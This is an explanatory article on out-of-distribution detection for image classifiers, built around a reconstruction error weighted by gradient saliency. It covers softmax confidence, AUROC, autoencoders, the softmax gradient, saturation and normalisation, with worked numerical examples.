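# Gradient saliency as a weight in out-of-distribution detection, and how far saliency can be trusted

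## Background: classifiers, input gradients and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier for handwritten digits will assign a digit even to a picture of a shoe, and an OOD detector should flag the picture instead. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give two cases where failing to flag an input does serious harm: a diagnostic model is given a case of a disease absent from its training data, or a self-driving car is in a situation where it should hand control to a human.

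Some detectors compare an input with a copy made by a second network and treat large differences as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. One refinement gives more weight to differences in the features that matter to the classifier. Gradient saliency, the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each input feature, can be used to estimate which features those are with little computation. It is uncertain whether this estimate is right and whether the weighting improves detection.

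### Logits and softmax scores

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small digit classifier, which serves as an example here. They used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, so the input has 784 features. The classifier has three layers of 256 neurons and misclassifies 1.69% of the test images.

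The network outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. These raw outputs are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The number $p_c$ is the softmax score of class $c$, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

A score of 0.99 for the class "7" does not mean that the input is almost certainly a 7. The scores depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. With three classes, logits of 9, 4 and 3 give the top class a score of 0.991. Logits of −2, −7 and −8 give it the same score, although every logit is now low. The exponential also magnifies modest gaps. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top score of 0.67, and raising the first logit to 5 lifts it to 0.98. The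 scores must also sum to 1 over the known classes, which leaves no option for "none of these". *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, attributes inflated confidence on OOD inputs to this forced competition between classes, and tries separate yes-or-no outputs for each class as an alternative.

The effect is large in practice. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to their digit classifier, the top softmax score averaged 0.91. On notMNIST, a set of letters in printed typefaces, it averaged 0.92. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is unsurprising. A model trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars.

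The top softmax score has some use, though, because correctly classified digits tend to score even higher than noise or letters do. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed a simple detector that flags an input when its top softmax score is low. Researchers still compare new methods with this softmax baseline.

### How to grade a detector

Most OOD detectors compute a nonconformity score, which is higher the less an input resembles the training data, and flag the input when the score reaches a threshold. For the softmax baseline, this score is the negative of the top softmax score.

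The usual measure of an OOD detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher nonconformity score than a random in-distribution input. Suppose two OOD inputs score 5 and 2, and three in-distribution inputs score 1, 3 and 4. The OOD input scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

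On this measure, the softmax baseline did respectably with Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, scoring 0.96 against handwritten characters from other scripts, 0.90 against Gaussian noise and 0.85 against notMNIST. It still compares fairly well with newer methods. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods on common benchmarks and found that none was consistently best. With ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs as the familiar data, the baseline scored 0.76 on the harder group of OOD images and 0.85 on the easier group. ASH, a later method, scored 0.78 and 0.96, but it did worse than the baseline on both groups when the familiar data were the small CIFAR-10 images.

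AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, so a detector with a decent AUROC can still be one that few people would want to deploy. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with the softmax baseline and similar scores, setting the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images passed. On average, more than 60% of the OOD images also passed. False alarms are a bigger problem when OOD inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about fifty false alarms for each genuine one, whatever its AUROC.

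### Unknown classes and changed conditions

An input can fall outside the training distribution in more than one way. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the classifier was not trained on, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier, so any label the classifier gives is wrong. Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between input and label. For example, a handwritten 7 on a coloured background is still a 7.

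Whether the second kind should count as OOD depends partly on what the detector is for. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, requires a model to withhold its prediction only when an input belongs to a new class. Zhang and colleagues likewise count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because a good classifier should still recognise the dog. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues count both kinds as OOD in *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, the 2021 paper that introduced the gradient-weighted score. They train on black-and-white digits and treat the same digits on coloured backgrounds as OOD, and they test unknown classes in separate experiments.

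So flagging a coloured 7 is correct under one convention and a mistake under the other, and AUROC figures from the two are not comparable. The distinction matters in practice because detectors often respond to the wrong kind of change. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that detectors meant to find new classes relied heavily on changes of style and condition, and that their performance dropped sharply when the test included known classes under changed conditions.

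### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the input $x$ into a short list of numbers. Its second half, the decoder, expands that list into a copy $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction error small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

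*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives an example of an autoencoder with 784 inputs, a bottleneck of 64 numbers and 784 outputs. Sixty-four numbers are too few to describe every possible 784-pixel image, but they can describe digits quite well because digits share smooth strokes, dark surroundings and a limited set of shapes. An autoencoder trained on digits relies on these regularities, so it distorts pictures that lack them. When the test images included a single shoe, the shoe's reconstruction error was more than three times the next largest. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) applies the same idea to a less artificial problem, ranking galaxy images by their average squared reconstruction error over 4,096 pixels. The top-ranked galaxy has about ten times the median error.

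For certain kinds of autoencoder, as *ZigZag* (2022) recounts, the reconstruction error has a direct mathematical connection to the log-probability of the data. But a small error does not prove that an input is familiar. An autoencoder with a very wide bottleneck could learn to copy every input unchanged, so it would reconstruct a shoe as accurately as a digit.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that even with a narrow bottleneck, autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies that lie far from all normal data. For example, a linear autoencoder with a one-number bottleneck learns a line through the training data and maps each input to the nearest point on that line. It therefore reconstructs any input on the line exactly, however far that input is from the training data. Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in non-linear autoencoders,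 on both tabular data and images. Reconstruction error is still a useful sign of novelty, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, rightly warns against treating it as a calibrated probability.

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel combined a classifier with reconstruction by attaching a decoder to a digit classifier and training another small network to judge from the result whether an input was normal. Average AUROC over five OOD sets rose from 0.93 with the softmax baseline to 1.00 with the new detector, after rounding. The comparison somewhat favours the new detector, because it was trained on blurred, rotated and noisy digits as examples of abnormal inputs and the baseline was not.

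The plain reconstruction error also counts every pixel equally, and this weakness motivates the use of saliency. Suppose an autoencoder misses 500 background pixels by 0.1 each and 5 pixels in the middle of a digit by 0.9 each. The background adds 5.0 to the squared error and the digit only 4.05, although those five pixels might distinguish a 3 from an 8. Cai and colleagues object that the error "treats all features of the input equally" when a small part of the input may largely decide the prediction. They therefore multiply each pixel's error by the derivative of the softmax score with respect to that pixel.

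Errors can be weighted by region without a classifier. *Learning Pathology-Sensitive Representations for Unsupervised Retinal OCT Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a reconstruction model for eye scans with an extra penalty on errors inside the retina, a region defined by anatomy, so errors in the background count for less. Gradient weights come from the classifier, so they are available even when no one can draw the relevant region in advance, but their usefulness is limited by how accurately the gradient reflects what the classifier uses.

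### The input gradient as a saliency map

Let $f(x)$ be one output of a classifier, such as the logit or the softmax score for the digit 7. The input gradient is the list of derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one for each of the 784 pixels. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when only that pixel changes slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in a single backward pass.

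Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed reading this list as a map of importance, crediting a similar earlier technique by Baehrens and colleagues. Their argument starts from a linear model, in which the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$$

Here the size of each weight in $w_c$ plainly shows how strongly the corresponding pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

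$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The gradient $w$ takes the place of the linear model's weights. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each derivative, and for a colour image they keep the largest of the three values at each pixel. The map therefore shows where a small change would affect the score most, but not whether the change would raise or lower it.

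They differentiated the logit rather than the softmax score. They explained this choice when describing a related experiment, in which they generated images that maximise a class's output. They noted that a softmax score can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall. Cai and colleagues cite this work for their saliency map but differentiate the softmax score.

To show that the maps carry information, Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in photographs, though the network had been trained only on class labels. They used a colour-segmentation algorithm to expand each map's brightest pixels into a full outline of the object, then drew a box around it. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's competition, which had been trained on object locations. This is impressive for a by-product of classification,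 but it shows only that large derivatives tend to lie on or near the object, not that the network bases its prediction on those pixels.

### Three meanings of importance

"Importance" can mean at least three quantities, which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) distinguish in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* using a linear model. An example is the score $5x_1 + x_2$ for an input with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$.

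- Sensitivity is the effect of a small change. It is 5 for the first feature and 1 for the second.
- Contribution is a feature's share of the present score. The first feature supplies 0.5 and the second 0.9, so the order is reversed.
- The effect of removal is the change in the score when the feature is gone. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the score by 0.9, but replacing it with a typical value of 0.8 lowers it by only 0.1.

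The input gradient measures sensitivity. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, brightening one pixel from 232 to 233 might lower an image classifier's score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. Contribution is harder to measure in a deep network. Multiplying each derivative by the pixel's value, as in the linear model, gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, even in a picture of a black camera. The most natural question is how removing part of the image changes the output. Zeiler and Fergus tested this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) by covering parts of an image and observing the classifier's output. The result depends on what replaces the covered part, and each covered patch requires a separate run of the network.

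In a nonlinear model, the derivative with respect to a feature can be zero even when removing the feature would change the score. Suppose the score equals $x$ up to a maximum of 1, and the feature $x$ is 3. The derivative is zero, but removing the feature by setting it to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an importance map shows the features the model's prediction depends on. A correctly computed gradient is not automatically faithful. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that it accurately describes the effect of infinitesimal changes made one pixel at a time, but that hardly anyone wants an explanation of those. A prediction may depend on combinations of pixels, or on a change far too large for the linear approximation to cover.

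Faithfulness also differs from usefulness to a detector. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so a fixed map with high weights in the centre and none at the edges would filter out irrelevant errors along the border. This map might well raise the AUROC, even though it would be the same for every classifier, including an untrained one. Conversely, if a digit classifier ignores the background, a faithful map gives the background almost no weight. A detector that uses this map will then overlook the only unfamiliar part of a 7 on a coloured background.

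Li and colleagues have evidence that the second problem is common, though their evidence concerns a network's internal features rather than pixels. They used a detector that measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. Restricting it to the directions that best separated a given OOD set raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the OOD inputs, and in their demonstration the directions that helped with one OOD set worsened detection on others.

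## Computing the gradient-weighted error

Cai and colleagues use a single network that both classifies an input and reconstructs it. Once they have trained it, scoring a new input $x$ takes four steps:

1. Predict a class $y$.
2. Compute $w = \partial S_y/\partial x$, the gradient of that class's score at $x$. Here $S_y$ is the softmax score, not the logit.
3. Reconstruct the input as $\hat{x}$.
4. Multiply each feature's error by its weight, square the products and add them up.

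In their notation the result is

$$A_{\text{saliency}} = \|w \cdot (x - \hat{x})\|^2$$

Leaving out $w$ gives the plain reconstruction error, which they use for comparison.

### A network that classifies and reconstructs

The network is a variant of the adversarial autoencoder. Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) proposed this design in *Adversarial Autoencoders* to control where an autoencoder places its codes, the numbers in its bottleneck. An ordinary autoencoder can scatter the codes of its training data in separate clumps, and training doesn't determine what the decoder outputs for a code in the gaps. Makhzani and colleagues therefore added a third network, the discriminator. It receives either a code from the encoder or a random sample from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and it outputs the probability that it received the random sample. Training adjusts the encoder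 until the discriminator can hardly tell the two apart, so the codes as a whole follow the Gaussian. When they trained on digits with a two-number code, the codes left no visible gaps, and points between the codes of real images decoded to plausible digits.

This property helps a detector. If a shoe's code falls in the region the Gaussian covers, the decoder will probably turn it into something like a digit, so the copy will differ a lot from the shoe.

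In the version that Cai and colleagues use, the encoder has a softmax layer that outputs the class scores and a linear layer that outputs a style code $z$. The decoder receives $z$ and the predicted class, written as a one-hot vector (1 for that class and 0 for every other). Since the label already specifies which digit to draw, $z$ only has to carry the rest, such as slant and stroke width. Makhzani and colleagues demonstrated this split by holding $z$ fixed and changing the label, which produced different digits in the same handwriting. Because the label names only the central digit in photographs of house numbers, the style code for those images also carried information about the digits to its left and right.

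Cai and colleagues include the label so that the detector can check the input and the prediction together. Suppose the encoder classifies a 4 as a 9. The decoder then draws a 9 in the style of that 4, closing a loop that the input leaves open. The reconstruction error falls on the pixels that distinguish the two digits, and the gradient should be large there too. Gradient weights ought to help most in cases like this. An input from an unknown class could produce a similar mismatch, because the encoder must assign it a known label.

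There is some evidence that the label matters, though it comes from a related network and uses the unweighted error. In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) trained autoencoders on six of the ten digits and tested them on all ten. The autoencoder with a class output reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the one without.

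Cai and colleagues used small networks in their 2021 experiments to keep detection fast. For images, the encoder has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, the decoder mirrors it, and the discriminator has three fully connected layers. For vibration data from a gearbox, they replaced the convolutional layers with fully connected ones. Despite its small size, the digit version classified 99.3% of MNIST test images correctly.

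The class output belongs to the encoder, so $w$ measures what the encoder's own classification is sensitive to. This is suitable if the encoder is also the classifier in use. If an engineer added the autoencoder to a separate classifier that was already deployed, the weights would describe the wrong network. This matters because two networks with the same accuracy can rely on different pixels. The engineer would need to take the gradient from the deployed classifier, which requires access to its internals.

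### Three training phases

Training alternates between three phases:

- **Reconstruction.** The encoder and decoder change so as to reduce $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.
- **Regularisation.** The discriminator first improves at separating Gaussian samples from style codes. The encoder then changes to make its codes harder to separate.
- **Classification.** The encoder changes so as to reduce the cross-entropy, which for a labelled image is $-\log S$ of the correct class.

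Makhzani and colleagues designed the classification phase for data with few labels. A second discriminator pushed the class output for unlabelled images towards a one-hot vector. Their network misclassified 1.9% of the test set when trained with 100 labelled digits, and 0.85% when trained with all the labels. Cai and colleagues have a label for every training image and use a fully supervised version.

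None of these phases uses the weights $w$. The reconstruction phase counts every pixel equally, and the gradient is used only when the trained network scores an input. The retinal model in the background section, by contrast, used its regional weights during training. Minimising the total squared error doesn't push the decoder to be especially accurate on the few pixels with large weights, so a familiar digit with one slightly misplaced stroke could get a high weighted score. Cai and colleagues compute the same score on the calibration set, so the alarm threshold reflects such errors, but the errors still make familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to separate.

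At test time the method generates ten reconstructions of each input by sampling from the encoding, scores each one, and combines the scores into p-values. The gradient depends on $x$ and not on $\hat{x}$, so one backward pass is enough for all ten, and weighting adds little computing time. On a desktop computer with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, Cai and colleagues measured roughly 21 to 24 milliseconds per input, and the weighted score took slightly longer than the plain one.

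### The derivative of the softmax score

Let $f_k$ be the logit of class $k$ and $S_k$ its softmax score. The quickest way to the derivative is to take the logarithm first:

$$\log S_y = f_y - \log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

Differentiating the last term gives $\sum_k e^{f_k}\nabla f_k / \sum_j e^{f_j}$, which is $\sum_k S_k \nabla f_k$. On the left, the derivative of $\log S_y$ is $\nabla S_y / S_y$. Multiplying through by $S_y$ gives

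$$\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial x} = S_y\left(\nabla f_y - \sum_k S_k \nabla f_k\right)$$

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) contains the same formula for a network's internal activations in place of its input pixels.

Inside the bracket, $\nabla f_y$ is the logit gradient, the map that Simonyan and colleagues proposed. The sum is the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by softmax score. Increasing a pixel's value therefore raises $S_y$ only if it raises the logit of $y$ by more than this average. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the equivalent condition for proportional changes in a feature.

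Subtracting the average logit gradient can reverse the sign of a pixel's effect. Suppose three classes have softmax scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and brightening a pixel raises their logits at rates of 1, 3 and 0. The average rate, weighted by softmax score, is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.3$. The softmax derivative for the top class is $0.7 \times (1 - 1.3) = -0.21$. Brightening the pixel raises the top class's logit but lowers its softmax score, because the second class's logit rises faster.

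The sum includes class $y$ itself. Separating it from its rivals gives a more informative form:

$$\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial x} = S_y(1 - S_y)\left(\nabla f_y - \sum_{k \neq y} \alpha_k \nabla f_k\right), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{S_k}{1 - S_y}$$

The factor $S_y(1 - S_y)$ is the same for every pixel, so it scales the whole map. It peaks at 0.25 when $S_y = 0.5$ and approaches 0 as $S_y$ approaches 0 or 1. The bracket determines the map's pattern by comparing the gradient of the predicted class's logit with those of the other classes, each weighted by its share of the remaining probability. If a digit classifier gives nearly all its probability to 4 and 9, the map for 4 is nearly proportional to the gradient of $f_4 - f_9$, and the logit for 0 hardly affects it.

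Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), call the bracket a weighted contrast and argue for it using a linear classifier. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for one feature shifts all the logits equally, so the softmax scores and predictions stay the same. The logit gradient for that feature changes by the amount added, which can be arbitrarily large, but the softmax gradient does not change.

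They also tested the difference on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks by changing every pixel slightly in the direction each map indicated. Steps along the softmax gradient raised the target class's probability and the accuracy more than steps along the logit gradient did. A higher logit often failed to improve either. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, although they learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on each pixel's change had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. The logit result is more informative than the softmax result, because following the gradient of a probability is expected to raise that probability.

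A second experiment used Grad-CAM, a coarser map that combines gradients with activations at an internal layer. Wang and Wang took photographs for which a bird classifier had a strong second choice, kept only the regions that the map showed as favouring this second species, and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second species had 29% of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 41% with maps from the logit and to 78% with maps from the softmax score. Eriksson and colleagues got 46% and 76%. The two species' logit maps for a photograph looked much alike because both logits depended on the whole bird, while the softmax maps picked out the parts that favoured one species over the other.

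This contrast helps explain a choice between two birds, but it could be a drawback when detecting unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, a classifier that separates cars from trucks labels a dog a truck. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so if wheels raise both logits equally, the softmax gradient gives them no weight. Yet the absence of wheels is one of the better reasons to suspect that a dog is neither a car nor a truck. A map of what separates the known classes can miss the features they share, and an OOD input may differ from them mainly in those features.

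### A worked example

Take a classifier with two classes and three input features. Only the difference between the two logits matters, and suppose it is

$$f_1 - f_2 = 2x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The classifier ignores $x_3$. Let the input be $x = (1, 1, 1)$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x} = (0.8, 1, 0.2)$.

The logit difference at $x$ is 2.5, so the softmax score of class 1 is $S = 1/(1 + e^{-2.5}) \approx 0.924$. With two classes, the gradient of $S$ is $S(1 - S)$ times the gradient of the logit difference. Here $S(1 - S) \approx 0.924 \times 0.076 \approx 0.070$, and multiplying this by 2, 0.5 and 0 gives the weights.

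| Feature | Input | Reconstruction | Error | Squared error | Weight | Squared weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.140 | 0.00079 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 0.68 | | 0.00079 |

The plain error is 0.68, and 94% of it comes from the feature the classifier ignores. The weighted score is about 0.00079, and all of it comes from $x_1$. Its small size doesn't matter by itself, because the detector compares weighted scores only with each other.

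If we swap the two errors, the reconstruction misses $x_1$ by 0.8 and $x_3$ by 0.2. The plain error is still 0.68, but the weighted score rises to 0.0126, sixteen times its previous value.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, describe a practical counterpart of $x_3$. An autoencoder may fail to reproduce fine detail in a car's camera images, which raises the plain error even when the detail doesn't affect the car's neural network. Ignoring such errors should reduce false alarms.

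The same zero weight can also hide an anomaly, like the coloured background behind a 7. If the input had $x_3 = 50$, far outside the training range, and the reconstruction still gave 0.2, the weighted score would remain 0.00079.

### The effect of squaring the weights

Written out feature by feature, the score is

$$A_{\text{saliency}} = \sum_i w_i^2 (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

The weight is squared along with the error, so doubling it quadruples the feature's contribution to the score. In the example, the weight of $x_1$ is four times that of $x_2$, so an error in $x_1$ counts sixteen times as much as an equal error in $x_2$. An error of 0.8 in $x_2$ would add as much to the score as the error of 0.2 in $x_1$.

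Squaring also removes the sign of each weight, as taking absolute values does.

Squaring the weights concentrates the score on the pixels where they are largest. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 1, a hundred others have a weight of 0.1, and the reconstruction misses all of them by the same amount. The single pixel then contributes as much as the other hundred together. This makes the detector quite dependent on the accuracy of the gradient at its peaks, because squaring amplifies the mistake if the gradient is large at a pixel by accident. Replacing $w_i$ with $\sqrt{|w_i|}$ gives a gentler weighting, $|w_i|(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$, in which each squared error counts in proportion to the size of the gradient. In the example, the hundred pixels would then contribute ten times as much as the one.

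### Elementwise or inner product

The dot in $\|w \cdot (x - \hat{x})\|^2$ is ambiguous. The calculations above read it as elementwise multiplication, which gives one product per feature. In much mathematical writing, a dot between two vectors means the inner product, which adds the products into a single number before squaring:

$$\left(\sum_i w_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)\right)^2$$

The elementwise reading is almost certainly intended, because the double bars denote the length of a vector and would be redundant around a single number. Cai and colleagues describe the measure as "weighting the reconstruction error" and say they aim to stop treating all features equally. The 2022 paper by Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos uses the same notation with a different importance map, normalised by its sum. It is more explicit, describing the error as weighted "for each input feature".

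The choice makes a real difference, because the inner product measures something else. By the linear approximation behind gradient saliency,

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i - \hat{x}_i) \approx S_y(x) - S_y(\hat{x})$$

The inner product estimates how much the softmax score would change if the classifier received the reconstruction instead of the input. In the worked example, the estimate is 0.028 and the true change is 0.033, from 0.924 at $x$ to 0.891 at $\hat{x}$. Squaring 0.028 gives 0.00079 again. The two readings agree here only because just one feature has both a nonzero error and a nonzero weight.

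The elementwise score and the inner product disagree when errors have opposite effects on the classifier's output. If the reconstruction is changed to $(0.8, 1.8, 0.2)$, it is too low on $x_1$ and too high on $x_2$, and the weighted errors become 0.028, −0.028 and 0. The elementwise score doubles to about 0.0016, while the inner product is exactly zero. This zero matches the classifier's output, since the logit difference at the reconstruction is $1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5$, the same as at the input. An inner-product detector would therefore raise no alarm, even though both features that the classifier uses are reconstructed incorrectly.

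The elementwise score can also miss small errors that add up in the same direction. If a hundred pixels each have a weighted error of 0.002, together they would lower the softmax score by about 0.2 according to the linear approximation. The elementwise score is only $100 \times 0.002^2 = 0.0004$, about half its value in the original example, where the softmax score moved by just 0.03. A low weighted error therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier would treat the input and its copy alike.

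Running the classifier on $\hat{x}$ and comparing the two softmax scores gives the exact change in the prediction. This takes one forward pass and needs no gradient or linear approximation, so it measures the change better than either version of the formula. The elementwise score is still useful because it registers errors in influential features even when their effects on the prediction cancel. In code, the two versions can differ by a single operator, so an implementation of the elementwise score should check that the product has one entry per feature before squaring it.

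## Choosing the output, the scale and the kind of map

The factor $S_y(1 - S_y)$ in the softmax gradient scales the whole map, so it doesn't change the relative values within one image. But a detector compares scores between images, and the factor can differ between two images by many orders of magnitude.

### How saturation shrinks the score

Multiplying both coefficients in the two-class example by four changes the logit difference to $8x_1 + 2x_2$. The classifier still makes the same decision on every input, but with more confidence. The reconstruction errors stay the same, and so does the direction of the gradient, because $x_1$ still has four times the weight of $x_2$.

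At $x = (1, 1, 1)$ the logit difference is now 10 and the softmax score is 0.99995. The factor $S(1 - S)$ falls from 0.070 to 0.000045, about 1,540 times lower. The coefficients are four times larger, so each weight is about 386 times smaller. Squaring then lowers the weighted score by a factor of about 150,000, from 0.00079 to 0.0000000053. This effect is called saturation, and it occurs because the softmax score is so flat near 0 or 1 that its gradient almost vanishes.

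Calibration can't correct for this because confidence varies from input to input. Comparing a new score with the calibration scores would only cancel a factor common to all inputs. Suppose the classifier gives a familiar digit a softmax score of 0.95, and the autoencoder reconstructs each of its pixels with an error of 0.01. An OOD image has the same logit gradients but a softmax score of 0.9999. Its weights are 475 times smaller, so the error would have to be 4.75 at every pixel to produce the same weighted score. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so the detector would rate the OOD image as more normal than the digit however bad the reconstruction was.

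Confident mistakes are a problem in the case where gradient weights looked most promising, a 4 that the encoder classifies as a 9. If the encoder's score for 9 is 0.9999, the weights on the pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9 are close to zero.

The same factor helps when the classifier has low confidence on an OOD input, because a softmax score near 0.5 makes the weights large. The unnormalised score therefore mixes reconstruction error with lack of confidence, which the softmax baseline already measures. How well this mixture detects OOD inputs depends on how often the classifier is confident about them.

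### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured this for several image classifiers. The digit classifier had an average top softmax score of 0.991 on MNIST test images, 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.654 on pictures of clothing. Saturation is therefore worse, on average, for the familiar digits, and the factor shifts the scores in the direction that helps detection.

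Despite the difference in averages, the confidence scores overlap widely. Of the letters, 37% exceeded the confidence level that 95% of the digits exceeded. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, 78% of house-number images exceeded the corresponding level. Small weights would reduce the reconstruction errors of many of these images, just as they do for familiar ones.

Hein and colleagues also searched for bad cases by changing each pixel of noise images by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's confidence. The average top score rose to 1.000 after rounding, higher than for real digits, although the images still looked nothing like digits. A detector with unnormalised softmax weights would give such images scores close to zero.

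There is a theoretical reason to expect saturation far from the data in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. As a number $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then changes linearly with $\alpha$, so the logit with the largest slope rises further and further above the others, and the softmax score of its class tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every $x$, provided that no two logits have identical slopes in a region.

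The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues still tested the construction on images by scaling up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. This took a median factor of 1.5 for the digit classifier and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. When they projected the results back to valid pixel values, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had a top score above 0.95, depending on the classifier.

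In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) consider what happens when a single feature is scaled and the others stay the same, as could happen if a sensor reported one reading in the wrong unit. They proved that if every logit in the final region depends on every feature, the gradient of each softmax score shrinks to zero. All the weights therefore vanish, including those of the features that didn't change.

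The worked example behaves in the same way. If $x_1$ rises from 1 to 10 with the original coefficients, and the autoencoder still outputs $(0.8, 1, 0.2)$, the plain error jumps from 0.68 to about 85. But the logit difference rises to 20.5, and the weighted score falls to about $5 \times 10^{-16}$, more than a trillion times lower than before. The detector therefore scores a much more unusual input as far less anomalous. In general, the error grows in proportion to the change while the weights shrink exponentially, so the weighted score falls.

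Inputs near a decision boundary are an exception. Ulmer and Cinà plotted gradient sizes for a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes and found bands of large gradients that followed the boundary far into regions without data. Elsewhere, the gradient faded with distance.

Hein and colleagues tried to reduce the overconfidence by adding noise images to the training data and penalising confident predictions on them and on their neighbours. This cut the average top score from 0.654 to 0.239 on clothing, but only from 0.821 to 0.752 on letters. Even where this training works, it may not fix the saliency weights, because a network that gives flat, low scores throughout a neighbourhood also has a small gradient there.

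### Normalising the weights

A more direct remedy is to divide each weight by the sum of the absolute weights:

$$\tilde{w}_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

In the example, normalisation changes the weights from 0.140, 0.035 and 0 to 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The classifier with fourfold coefficients has much smaller weights in the same proportions, so its normalised weights are the same. Both classifiers give a score of $(0.8 \times 0.2)^2 = 0.0256$. For the input with $x_1 = 10$, the normalised score is about 54, so the detector now treats that input as out-of-distribution.

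Normalisation discards the overall size of the gradient. This removes the factor $S_y(1 - S_y)$, as intended, but also any information about how steeply the logits respond to the input. The weights add up to 1 whether the input is right on a decision boundary or hardly any small change to it would move the prediction. If the size of the gradient helps to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is the premise of the detector ODIN, the normalised score can't use it. This loss is probably acceptable, because a designer who wants the information can compute it as a separate score, where its effect is visible rather than hidden inside a reconstruction error.

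When the formula squares the weights, dividing them by their sum makes the score depend on how concentrated the map is. Suppose the autoencoder's error is 0.1 on each of an image's 784 pixels. If the map puts all its weight on one pixel, the score is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If the map spreads its weight evenly, each pixel has a weight of 1/784 and the score is only about 0.000013. The errors are identical, but the concentrated map gives a score 784 times higher. An OOD input with a diffuse map could therefore go undetected.

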